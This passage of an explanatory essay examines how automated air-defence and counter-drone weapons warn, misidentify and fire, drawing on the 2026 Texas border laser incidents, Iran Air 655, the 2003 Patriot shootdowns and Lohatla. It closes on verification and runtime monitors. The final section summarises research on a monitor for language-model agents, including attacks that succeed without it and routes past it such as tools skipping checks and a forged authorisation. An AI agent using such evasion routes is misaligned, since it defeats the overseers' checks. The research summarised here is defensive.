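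The government's first public explanation was that the military had stopped a drone incursion by a cartel. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy later said he did not think poor communication had caused the problem. If the emails are genuine, he had a point, because the Pentagon had received the FAA's warning and overruled it. But nobody gave the FAA notice of the shot itself. With that notice, controllers could have kept aircraft out of one area for a few minutes.

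### The border agency's own drone near Fort Hancock

Two weeks later, soldiers of the task force shot down a drone that they took for a threat near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles south-east of El Paso. DefenseScoop's *Troops downed Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* reports that the drone belonged to CBP, which had launched it without coordinating with the task force. This time the soldiers had authority to fire. DefenseScoop dates the incident to Wednesday 25 February, while Funk and Toropin date it to the Thursday, when the agencies acknowledged it.

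In a joint statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA described "a seemingly threatening unmanned aerial system operating within military airspace". They said the incident happened far from any town, with no commercial aircraft nearby. They did not name the weapon, but later reports identified it as the same type of laser.

It isn't clear whether the FAA knew beforehand. One of DefenseScoop's sources said the military had coordinated its use of the weapon with the FAA. DroneXL (2026), a trade site, reports that the FAA found out afterwards, and that no agency had a live picture of everything in the air to share with the others. Both accounts may be partly right if the FAA had agreed to the weapon's use in general and heard about this shot later. The FAA closed the airspace around Fort Hancock from the Thursday night until 24 June. The closure was smaller than the one at El Paso and did not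 affect commercial flights.

Unlike the balloon, this drone had an operator whom the soldiers could easily have reached. The operator worked for the same government and would presumably have answered. The clause that tells troops to consider identifying the operator had been law for ten weeks. A Pentagon official told The New York Times that a preliminary internal report confirmed that CBP had not given notice, so the first failure was CBP's. But the soldiers knew that border officers flew drones in the area, and calling to ask about this one would have carried little risk unless it really was about to attack.

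In both cases the missing warning was between agencies, which is the easiest kind to give. An agency can give notice the day before that a drone will fly along a certain stretch between two and four o'clock. Everyone involved speaks the same language and believes the sender, so the difficulties that stopped drivers in Baghdad from understanding a spotlight don't apply.

### The tests, the agreement and the August shootdowns

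The two incidents led to a test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March. DefenseScoop's report on the test relies largely on the account of Colonel Scott McLellan, deputy director of the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. Testers fired the laser from its maximum effective range at the fuselage of a Boeing 767 on the ground for up to eight seconds and found no structural damage. They also flew aircraft behind simulated targets. Airliners constantly broadcast their position by a signal called ADS-B, and the laser blocks itself from firing when it picks up a signal from near its line of fire.

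The laser was once tracking a test target, without firing, when it shut down unexpectedly. The testers were puzzled until they found that an aircraft approaching Albuquerque, many miles away, had crossed within about one degree of the line to the target. McLellan called this a tipping point because it showed the FAA that the lock worked.

The demonstration is good evidence that the lock can detect an airliner, but weaker evidence about other things in the sky. The lock depends on the aircraft announcing itself by ADS-B, which small drones don't normally carry, so it would probably not have saved the drone at Fort Hancock. The fuselage test concerned damage to metal, but an analyst quoted by ABC News was also worried about blinded pilots and scrambled electronics. The beam should also be weakest at maximum range. McLellan said the testers fired from various distances, but the Pentagon did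 not release the results.

On 10 April the two agencies announced a safety agreement. The FAA (2026) stated that proper safety controls were in place and that the laser posed no undue risk to passenger aircraft. Neither agency would give reporters the text, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). FOD News' *FAA Greenlights Anti-Drone Laser Weapons Near Commercial Flight Paths Along US Border* adds that the Pentagon agreed to notify the FAA before using the laser, and that the FAA ordered aircraft within five nautical miles of the border in the affected areas to carry ADS-B. FOD News is a small trade site, but the order would make sense because it would close the main gap in the automatic lock.

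The agreement deals with the problem at El Paso, but the published statement mentions no procedure for CBP to tell soldiers about its own flights, which was the problem at Fort Hancock. In June, Gabe Vasquez, a congressman from New Mexico, proposed amendments that would require the Pentagon to report on how it coordinates with the other agencies (Lopez 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport closure*).

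The task force used the laser again on 25 and 26 August, bringing down three drones in the Rio Grande Valley. Officials did not at first make clear whether the drones were over the United States or Mexico (Corpi, 2026, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*). By 7 September the count had reached 11, and officers told CBS News that they now coordinated regularly with the FAA. The border-wide ban on drones followed in October, seven weeks after the first of these shots, although narrower restrictions may have applied before.

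The officers also said that the number of drones probing the border in the valley had fallen by about 75%. Losing a drone does warn its pilot and his friends. But the figure covers less than two weeks in one valley, and pilots who had seen the laser could have moved along the river. That would reconcile the fall with Filler's statement about a month later that the military had detected 378 incursions in 30 days and that the trend was upwards.

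### Bullfrog

A gun can also carry out the last step. The Marines will mount Bullfrog, the robotic machine gun they chose in July 2026, on a counter-drone system called L-MADIS, which TechSpot describes as two light off-road vehicles. Roaten reports in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon* that the system already has electronic warfare equipment. A crew could therefore jam a drone first and shoot only if that failed. TechSpot reports that the first contract is worth $6.2 million and covers the version with a 7.62 mm machine gun. But Roaten reports that the maker disclosed no amount and that it was unclear which of four versions the Marines would get. The largest version carries a 30 mm cannon.

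The Bullfrog gun finds, identifies and tracks its targets by itself, and an operator approves the shot. Its range is 800 metres, so it cannot reach the drone in the worked example for the first 23 of the 47 seconds. The defenders can use that time to check the list and message the pilot without delaying a shot. The operator then has another 23 seconds to decide and fire. The gun fires 850 rounds a minute, or about 14 a second, and bullets that miss fall to the ground, so there is good reason to try jamming first over a town.

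If several drones arrive together, the operator may have only a few seconds for each and will tend to approve whatever targets the software proposes. That is tolerable when every target is a drone and no friendly aircraft are flying. It would be much less tolerable if the target were a person, and Bullfrog can also identify and track people.

Unlike the Sentry Tech, Bullfrog may have no way to warn anyone. Neither TechSpot nor Roaten mentions a loudspeaker or a warning light on it, and a weapon for shooting down drones doesn't need one. If an army aimed it at a person on the ground, the operator's decision could be the only step between detection and firing. Someone would have to think of adding a loudspeaker and a searchlight before the gun was deployed where people walk.

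### The warning lasers over Washington

Air defenders around Washington have used lasers since 2005 to warn pilots without harming them. A special zone surrounds the city out to about 30 nautical miles, and pilots who enter it must file a flight plan, transmit an assigned code and stay in radio contact. Many enter without noticing. If one of them is off course and does not respond, the air defenders can point a narrow beam, flashing red and green, at the aircraft. The beam is safe for the eyes at any distance.

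The signal works because pilots can look up its meaning in advance. The FAA's manual tells pilots who see it and are not already talking to air traffic control to turn away from the centre of the zone immediately and call on an emergency frequency. A pilot who ignores the beam can expect military aircraft to fly alongside, and one who then ignores the aircraft may face force. The beam reaches a pilot whose radio is off or on the wrong channel, and an aircraft flying alongside is hard to overlook.

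The defenders can also check whether a pilot has responded to a warning, because radar shows within seconds if the aircraft turns away, and the pilot can explain himself by radio. At 100 knots, a light aircraft takes about 18 minutes to fly the 30 nautical miles from the edge of the zone to the centre, so the defenders have time to try every step and watch for a response. They would have much less time with a fast jet. The beam also works only if somebody is looking out of the window in reasonable weather, and an instruction in a manual helps only if the pilot remembers it.

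Drone pilots have had no such preparation, just as the Baghdad drivers had none for the spotlight. A flashing beam might show up on a drone's camera, but the pilot watching the screen has not been taught to turn back when he sees it. The closest equivalent would be a standard message that every controller displayed when a defender sent it, with an instruction such as "turn south now" and a few seconds to comply. Manufacturers would have to build it in, and pilots would have to learn it, perhaps in the test that many of them already take. It would not work against a drone on a stored route or a smuggler who had modified his controller. But twenty seconds would probably be enough for the hobbyist who had missed the notice, or the border officer whose flight nobody had put on the list.

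## Air-defence misfires and where warning or override failed

There are almost no public records of a sentry gun shooting the wrong person, but that is weak evidence of how often it happens. Few armies own such guns, and those armies decide what to publish. When a gun kills someone at a fence, the only witnesses may be the crew who fired it, and they may record the dead person as an infiltrator. The Israeli army would not say how many people it had shot with Sentry Tech, so outsiders cannot work out how many were farmers.

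The loss of an aircraft is hard to hide because relatives, airlines and allied governments demand an explanation. The weapon's computer has often also recorded what the sensors measured and which buttons the crew pressed. Official investigations of air-defence accidents are therefore the best evidence of how a graduated response fails. They are an imperfect guide to sentry guns, because aircraft move much faster than people and a pilot cannot surrender by raising his hands. But both kinds of crew have to classify a contact, warn it if they can and decide whether to fire, so a sentry-gun crew could make many of the same mistakes.

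### Iran Air 655: how an airliner became a fighter

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on the airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft, but people decided to fire. Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key after his superior had agreed that he could engage.

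The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes.

| Time (GMT) | Nautical miles from the ship | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Radar detects the airliner taking off from Bandar Abbas |
| 06:49 | 40 | The crew send the first radio warning |
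| 06:50 | 34 | An operator reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:52 | 20 | The aircraft reaches the distance at which Rogers had planned to fire, but he waits |
| 06:53 | 15 to 16 | USS Sides, a frigate in the area, sends a warning |
| 06:54:05 | Just under 12 | Rogers turns the key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | The first missile hits |

The ship detected the airliner but misidentified it about three minutes into the flight. The error arose in identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ship sends a radio query and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The airliner replied throughout with the ordinary code its control tower had assigned. But the operator had set the query to a particular distance, and the setting did not follow the aircraft automatically. It stayed on Bandar Abbas, which is also a military airfield, for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had left. A military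 code came back once, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced an F-14.

In the final minute, another operator called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The tapes show it was climbing steadily. Navy medical experts suggested that the crew, who had heard warnings of an attack that weekend, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected. The experts called this "scenario fulfillment". The officer who passed the reports to Rogers had the correct altitude on the console in front of him but did not check it. He said later that he had no reason to doubt his colleagues.

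The engagement went ahead although other people had doubts. One officer jumped up and told Rogers that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Operators on the Sides took it for a regular Iranian passenger flight, and their captain judged that it was no threat to his ship.

The missiles could not launch until several people had completed their steps in the firing sequence. The officer coordinating air defence, who was new to the post, repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, and his console kept prompting him to select a weapon. Nobody rechecked the altitude during the delay.

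### Why the airliner did not answer

The Vincennes began its warnings five minutes before Rogers turned the firing key, so there was time for a reply. The problems were the radio channel and the wording of the warnings.

Most of the warnings went out on 243 megahertz, the military distress frequency, and could not have reached the crew because the airliner had no radio for it. The American investigation lists five warnings on that frequency and four on 121.5 megahertz, the civil distress frequency. Investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, counted seven and four, according to UPI (1988). The Navy's briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf had already said that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency.

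The habit probably came from challenging military aircraft. In the month before the accident, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial aircraft. The crews therefore had almost no practice in warning airliners, even though at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in the region in one week that July.

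The airliner's crew should have been able to hear the other four warnings. Their company had told them to monitor 121.5 MHz at all times. The American investigators thought the pilot probably was not listening, because he was climbing after take-off and had to talk to two control centres. The ICAO team left open the possibility that the crew heard the warnings but did not realise they were meant for their aircraft.

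The pilot could easily have failed to realise that the calls were meant for him. One addressed an "unidentified aircraft on course 207, speed 350, altitude 7000". He had filed a flight plan, was transmitting the code he had been given and was talking to controllers, so he had little reason to think of himself as unidentified. The speeds could also have misled him. A ship's radar measures speed over the ground, while a pilot's main speed dial shows a lower figure at altitude because the air is thinner. When the ship called an aircraft flying at 360 knots and 10,000 feet, the airliner's dial would have shown about 310 in still air. Another call gave the position in latitude and longitude, which a busy pilot would have had to compare with his own.

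The Navy's investigators also found that the wording of the standard warnings did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the ship was calling.

Only the warning from the Sides was specific to Flight 655, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Warning to Iran Jet Came Seconds Before Attack, Report Says*, which cites the ICAO report. The ICAO report puts the call about 40 seconds before the missile hit. Rogers turned the key 38 seconds before impact, so the pilot would have had about two seconds to respond before then. The distances in the American timeline suggest that the call came somewhat earlier, about 40 seconds before Rogers turned the key. Even that is a short time to recognise a first warning, decide what to do and start a turn that a radar operator would notice.

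The Navy's orders called for a graduated response that did not stop after one step. Further measures included locking on with fire-control radar, shooting flares, flashing searchlights and firing warning shots. Few of these would have helped, because airliners normally carry no equipment that detects a radar lock, and visibility that day was only about 8 to 10 miles. Radio was the only way to warn an airliner 20 miles away, so escalating meant repeating a call that had already failed.

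Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June another American ship, USS Halyburton, challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot answered, turned as directed and immediately had a near miss with another airliner. The ship's crew had given a clear instruction without knowing what other aircraft were in the way.

### How much the silence mattered

Two senior American officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about what had been decisive. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that neither this report nor the F-14 label had changed the outcome. He wrote that without the label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

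Task force orders classed every aircraft leaving Iran as an unknown, assumed enemy, so an airliner had to show that it was not hostile by answering a call its crew might not hear. If Crowe was right, this rule was at least as dangerous as the errors. In its later pleadings at the International Court of Justice, the United States still described the aircraft as shot down "upon failure to respond to repeated radio warnings". The description is accurate, but failure to respond was poor evidence of hostile intent, as it was with drivers at checkpoints in Iraq.

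Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, which had let an airliner fly into a gunfight, and he called the airliner crew's failure to monitor the civil frequency negligent. The investigators cleared Rogers and his crew of negligence. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (1992) attributed the loss to "events and errors in identification of the aircraft". Whoever was to blame, a warning system for airliners has to work even when the pilot is distracted.

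By August the task force had issued a revised warning, and Crist said he would have the "assumed enemy" rule corrected. The investigators recommended showing altitude on the large screens the captain used, making the IFF query follow the selected aircraft, and training crews with simulated airliners present.

### Two friendly aircraft and the Patriot

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side. On 22 March a Patriot hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. In early April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

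In both cases the Patriot's software matched an aircraft with the target profile of a missile. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, so the crew believed it was coming for them. It classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriots were deployed in that war to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that they had no assigned role against aircraft.

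A Patriot battery gives no warning that a pilot can hear. The nearest thing to a challenge is the IFF query, which MIT Technology Review describes as an exchange of coded signals with friendly aircraft. A transponder in the aircraft answers, normally without the pilot's involvement. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the Tornado's transponder failed, probably because it had lost power, but seemed to the crew to be working normally. The two men therefore did not know that the battery had challenged them or that their aircraft had failed to reply.

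The failure was part of a wider problem. The Defense Science Board found that the military IFF mode "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. If a battery treats a missing reply as evidence of an enemy, a faulty transponder makes it more likely to fire on a friendly crew.

The British board of inquiry did not conclude that the transponder was the only cause. The UK Ministry of Defence lists among the contributory factors the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules for firing at them, the crew's training and the battery's "autonomous" operation. "Autonomous" here means that the crew, who launched the missile themselves, were working without the battery's normal links to headquarters because its communications equipment had not arrived.

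The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that the army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting might therefore have saved the aircraft even without a warning. It would also have been frightening, because a crew that waits too long to engage a real anti-radiation missile may die. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules when it misidentified the aircraft. US Central Command also found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to the military news release *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

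As with Nicola Calipari's death in Baghdad, investigators accepted that soldiers had killed people on their own side while following the rules, so the rules needed to change.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, and Patriot batteries shot down two of the aircraft, a low rate of one per 20,500 sorties. The Defense Science Board pointed out that some 60 Patriot units watched this traffic, giving them millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. With two million chances, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to cause two shootdowns.

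The batteries engaged eleven targets. Nine were enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas the batteries defended, and two, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. Even a tiny error rate produced a large share of wrong shots because real attackers were so rare, as they are for software that watches a fence in peacetime.

The board thought the Patriot's operation was poorly suited to these conditions. Its operating protocol was "largely automatic", which would be necessary in a heavy missile attack, but friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Batteries also received little information from other radars, so crews could seldom check their radar picture against another. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and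 some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

The board recommended repairing the IFF system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Safe corridors are like marked paths through a minefield. They help even if an aircraft's transponder fails, as long as the battery's crew knows where the corridors are and the pilot stays inside them.

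### Trusting the computer and trusting colleagues

Automation bias is the tendency of people who rely too heavily on automated advice to accept it without checking and to overlook evidence against it. The Patriot crews showed this bias, but the fault was not theirs alone, because the army had taught them to trust the software and had given them little other information. A human in the loop adds less protection than one might expect when that person has only a minute to decide, one screen to consult and instructions to trust it.

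The Vincennes shows the opposite problem. Its computer had the right altitude and transponder code, but the crew relied on what they told each other instead. The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the system. More human control would not have helped, because people already controlled every important step.

In all three shootdowns, a person or system labelled the aircraft early, and those who acted on the label did not test it against independent evidence. A second opinion is useful only if the person giving it has not already heard the first. On the Vincennes, someone called the aircraft an "F-14" over a shared voice circuit, and most of the people who could have corrected the label heard it before they looked for themselves. The operators on the Sides had the aircraft on their own radar, and some kept to their own view. A sentry-gun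 crew could easily get a similar independent check by having a second operator look at the intruder on video before learning how the software or the first operator had classified him.

### Lohatla: a gun that was not choosing targets

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 others during an exercise at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla. Writers often cite the accident as the case of a robot gun that went out of control. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, gave parliament the main facts four days later. Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, on the first day that the soldiers involved used live ammunition. Technicians had just finished repairing the gun when it fired a burst lasting an eighth of a second, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007).

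The first newspaper account, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), was very different. It described a computerised gun that swung wildly and emptied both of its 250-round magazines while an officer tried to stop it. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) combined the two versions, describing a burst that lasted an eighth of a second and ended when the ammunition ran out.

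A gun of this type fires roughly 1,100 rounds a minute from its two barrels combined, so it would need about 27 seconds to fire the 500 rounds in the newspaper's version. In the eighth of a second given in the official version, it would fire two or three. That seems few for 24 casualties, even with explosive shells, so the official figure may be too low. But even a one-second burst would have ended before anyone could reach a switch, so an override could have saved many people only if the newspaper's version is right.

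The cause was also disputed. Early theories included a software fault, but in January 2008 the army's board of inquiry and the police both blamed a mechanical failure and ruled out software and negligence (Engelbrecht, *Software acquitted*, 2008). The fault was in the connection between a lever that selects hand or motor drive and the mechanism that turns the gun. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports the same finding. Eight days before the announcement, an opposition party was still complaining that the minister had not released the board's report (Mail & Guardian, *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report*, 2008).

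The mechanical explanation is the best supported, since two investigations agreed on it, but an army inquiry into an army gun would be more convincing if outsiders could examine the evidence. If the explanation is correct, Lohatla is weak evidence about autonomous targeting, because the gun had not detected or classified the soldiers as targets. It failed to stay in its safe state, and nobody could have restored that state in time. The obvious protections are physical, such as a metal stop that prevents the barrel from turning towards its own side, and a rule that nobody stands within the gun's reach while it is loaded.

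### Shootdowns since 2024

These accidents have continued despite better sensors. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived. The US Navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the crew had mistaken the returning jets for anti-ship missiles and that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available. Investigators blamed his poor grasp of the situation, too little training with the rest of the group, and a crew who did not challenge him forcefully enough.

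The aircraft belonged to the carrier that the cruiser was there to protect, so others in the group knew where the aircraft were. Other people also knew where the border agency's drone was when soldiers shot it down near Fort Hancock.

Three days after the Gettysburg incident, an Azerbaijan Airlines passenger jet crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. President Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian air-defence missiles, fired during a Ukrainian drone attack, had exploded near the jet. The passengers would have been safer if controllers had closed the airspace before the jet arrived, because a closure is a standing warning that protects people even when an air-defence battery fires in error.

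In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to US Central Command. All six crew members survived. In its announcement, Central Command said Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time, but did not explain how the defenders had misidentified the jets. Automatic defences are most useful during heavy attacks, when crews also have the least time to recognise friendly aircraft.

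### The attacks that these systems stopped

A list of accidents omits the lives that air defences saved. In 2003 Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Any one of them could have killed more people than the two mistaken shootdowns did. The board's report criticised those shootdowns but called the missile defence a substantial success.

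Holding fire can also be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles and killed 37 American sailors, although Iraq was not at war with the United States. The Stark had not fired. Commanders then received revised rules stressing that they need not wait to be shot at before firing. The change was meant to prevent a repeat, but it made firing by mistake more likely. Investigators listed the Stark attack among the influences on Rogers's decision 14 months later.

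These successes justify automatic defence against missiles. They are much weaker support for firing quickly at anything that might have people inside, because most of the remedies in these cases would barely have weakened the defence. A working transponder, a warning on the right frequency and a list of friendly flights do not delay a shot at a ballistic missile. Only a longer wait before firing does, and that wait usually does little to weaken the defence when the target is a person walking towards an unmanned turret.

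The table covers the cases in which an official inquiry published enough to identify the step that failed.

| Case | Who controlled the shot | Step that failed | Remedy or official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The captain, who turned the firing key | Classify and warn: a false F-14 label, and calls that the pilot could not hear or recognise | Revised wording for warnings; a promised correction to the "assumed enemy" rule; recommended changes to displays and training |
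| British Tornado, 2003 | The crew, acting on the software's classification | Classify: a match with a missile profile, and no IFF reply | Recommended IFF repairs, safe corridors and more operator control |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | A largely automatic system with a crew | Classify: a match with a ballistic missile profile | The same recommendations |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Nobody intended a shot | Stand down: a mechanical fault, by the official account | Army and police investigations |
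| US Navy F/A-18, 2024 | The captain of the Gettysburg | Classify: returning jets taken for missiles | An investigation that faulted the captain's decision, the crew's backup and the group's training |

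## Testing whether a system obeys its graduated-response rules

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado followed its self-defence rules, and so, by the Army's account, did the soldier who killed Nicola Calipari. An army therefore has to show that an automated defence obeys its rules and also find out how often it will shoot the wrong person while obeying them. The army can largely use mathematics to check that the system obeys its rules, but it needs field trials and good records to find out how often the system will shoot the wrong person.

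### A rule small enough to prove

A state machine is a program that is always in one of a few named states and moves between them only under listed conditions. The example below controls a sentry gun with an operator. In *Watch*, the gun is safe and the camera tracks anything that moves. In *Warn*, a loudspeaker plays a ten-second order to turn back. In *Wait*, a timer runs. In *Ready*, the gun can fire if the operator approves. In *Fire*, it fires one burst, and in *Hold* it is safe again.

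| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Warn | Someone who matches the target profile crosses a line on the ground |
| Warn | Wait | The message has played to the end, and the timer starts at zero |
| Wait | Ready | 20 seconds have passed and the person is still advancing |
| Ready | Fire | The operator approves |
| Any state | Fire | The immediate-threat flag is on and the operator approves |
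| Fire | Hold | The burst ends |
| Warn, Wait or Ready | Hold | The person stops, turns back or surrenders |
| Any state | Hold | The operator presses stop, or the link fails (this overrides every other row) |
| Hold | Watch | A guard resets the gun, which erases the record of the warning |

The army wants to be sure that the gun never starts a burst unless a warning ended at least 20 seconds earlier or the immediate-threat flag is on. An engineer would write this as:

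always: Fire → (warned and timer ≥ 20) or threat

Formal verification means proving such a property for every possible sequence of inputs, instead of testing only some of them. The proof here works backwards from *Fire*, which only two rows lead to. One requires the threat flag, so it satisfies the property. The other starts from *Ready*. The system can enter *Ready* only from *Wait*, after 20 seconds, and can enter *Wait* only from *Warn*, after the whole message has played. Every burst without the flag therefore follows a complete warning and a full wait.

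A program called a model checker can do the same work by visiting every combination of values that the gun can reach and looking for one that breaks the rule. There are at most 504 combinations, made up of six states, 21 timer values (0 to 20), and two values each for the threat flag and the record of a warning.

This is most useful when a change looks harmless. Suppose a designer sends the gun from *Fire* back to *Ready* instead of to *Hold* so that it can fire again quickly. The checker would report a path that breaks the rule. The threat flag comes on by mistake, the gun fires from *Watch* and moves to *Ready*, the flag goes off, and the operator approves a second burst at someone who has heard no warning. A tester who tried only ordinary approaches could easily miss this path.

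Engineers have proved properties of this kind for real control software, including that of the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Metro. The main obstacle is the number of combinations, which doubles with each extra yes-or-no variable, so 20 more variables would turn 504 combinations into about 528 million. *Unmanned System Safety Precepts* (Demmick and Fornoff, 2018), a presentation of US military safety guidance, gives this growth as one reason testing gets harder as autonomy increases. One of its precepts is to separate safety-critical software, physically and functionally, from software whose behaviour is unpredictable. The software that permits firing can then stay small enough for engineers to prove that it obeys its rules, however complicated the camera software becomes.

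### Errors that the proof cannot catch

The proof covers only the control software. If the official explanation of the Lohatla accident is right, a mechanical fault made the gun fire, and even a perfect proof would not have saved anyone. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 American directive, which lists software coding errors among the causes of unintended engagements, along with human error, malfunctions, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks.

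The larger gap is in the inputs, because the program can reliably measure 20 seconds by itself but depends on sensors to establish that a person is there, is still advancing and is a threat. A deaf shepherd who keeps walking through the message and the wait can be shot without the system breaking the rule. The software may also treat the message as played to the end when the loudspeaker's cable has been cut.

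Most of the uncertainty comes from the immediate-threat flag. Suppose 1,000 harmless people cross the line over several years. If the software wrongly matches 1% of them to the target profile, those ten people still get a warning and 20 seconds to respond. With a warning that works on 66% of people, as in the earlier example, about seven of them turn back. If the software instead wrongly turns on the threat flag for 1%, those ten may get no warning at all. Their only protection is then the operator, whose screen shows the label "threat". The same error rate does more damage in the threat flag than in target matching because it can remove the warning.

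Designers can narrow the exception by defining it with things sensors measure well. For instance, the flag might come on only when a microphone and a camera both register a gunshot, or when a vehicle is within 50 metres and moving faster than 10 metres a second. "Hostile intent" is a much worse definition, because somebody has to train software to guess it.

A narrow exception gives some real attackers more time. A runner at 5 metres a second covers 150 metres during a 10-second message and a 20-second wait. An army that can start its warning at 300 metres can probably accept that. One that first sees people at 100 metres will want a broader exception, and more of its shots will then depend on the flag.

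### How many trials are enough

Testers have to measure how often a camera mistakes a shepherd's crook for a rifle, because no proof can establish it. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

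If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At five minutes for each approach, that takes 2,500 hours, or more than 300 eight-hour days on the range. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from about 1% to about 1.6%, and testers would need roughly 470 trials in total, with only that one failure, to bring it back to 1%.

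Trials are also less independent than they look. If ten soldiers each walk up to the gun 30 times in the same field on the same dry afternoon, the testers may learn little more from the 300 approaches than they would from ten. Ten trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 26%.

Even a large number of independent trials measures performance only under test conditions. The soldiers on a range know that nobody will shoot them. They understand the language of the warning and have probably heard it before, and none of them is a child, drunk or trying to fool the camera. Testers can hire actors, add fog and hide weapons under coats, but they can only test conditions they have thought of. Ethics committees also wouldn't let them frighten people as badly as a real gun would.

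Testers can simulate 30,000 approaches with little effort, which is a good way to look for faults in the software. But a simulated shepherd behaves as a programmer expects a shepherd to behave, so a run that finds no faults does not show how real people will respond.

### Monitors that can block a shot

As well as testing a system before use, an army can have a second program check each shot. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed this in 2007 as an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. His program sat between a robot's planning software and its weapons. It held prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and it allowed lethal force only if the robot's orders required it and no prohibition applied. In a simulation, the governor stopped a drone from attacking fighters at a cemetery. The simulation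 had already labelled the place as a cemetery, so the governor depended on its inputs, as the state machine did.

Engineers now call such a program a runtime monitor. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) presents one built for language models that organise medical evacuations and military supplies. One of its rules allows an aircraft to launch only if medical clearance and launch authority both arrived within a set time beforehand. This rule has nearly the same form as the rule for the gun, although the monitor controls no weapons.

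The monitor tries each proposed action on a copy of the simulated world and allows the real action only if the result meets its rules on place, timing and the meaning of any text. In each of the two military simulations, nine attacks made up of steps that looked harmless individually all succeeded without the monitor, and none succeeded with it. The monitor did not block any step of nine legitimate missions. Each check took microseconds, so the delay would be a poor reason to leave a monitor out of a gun.

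The monitor's rules are better than the state machine above in one respect, because authority to release one casualty's records does not cover another's. The state machine records only that a warning has played, so if a second man steps in front of the first after 20 seconds, the gun treats the second man as warned. A better version would keep a separate record for each person it tracks, though it would still depend on the camera to tell them apart.

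The monitor also separates definite violations from presumed ones, which it detects by a rough method such as keyword matching. The owner decides whether a presumed violation blocks the action or goes to an operator. A gun's threat flag could work similarly. A gunshot registered by two sensors might count as definite. If an image classifier labels someone hostile, that would count only as presumed and would not by itself cancel the warning.

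Kekatos and colleagues also found ways to get past their own monitor. Three software tools moved records without passing through one of the checks, and a forged authorisation satisfied a rule. A gun would have equivalent weaknesses, such as a maintenance switch that fires it directly or a false message that the warning has played.

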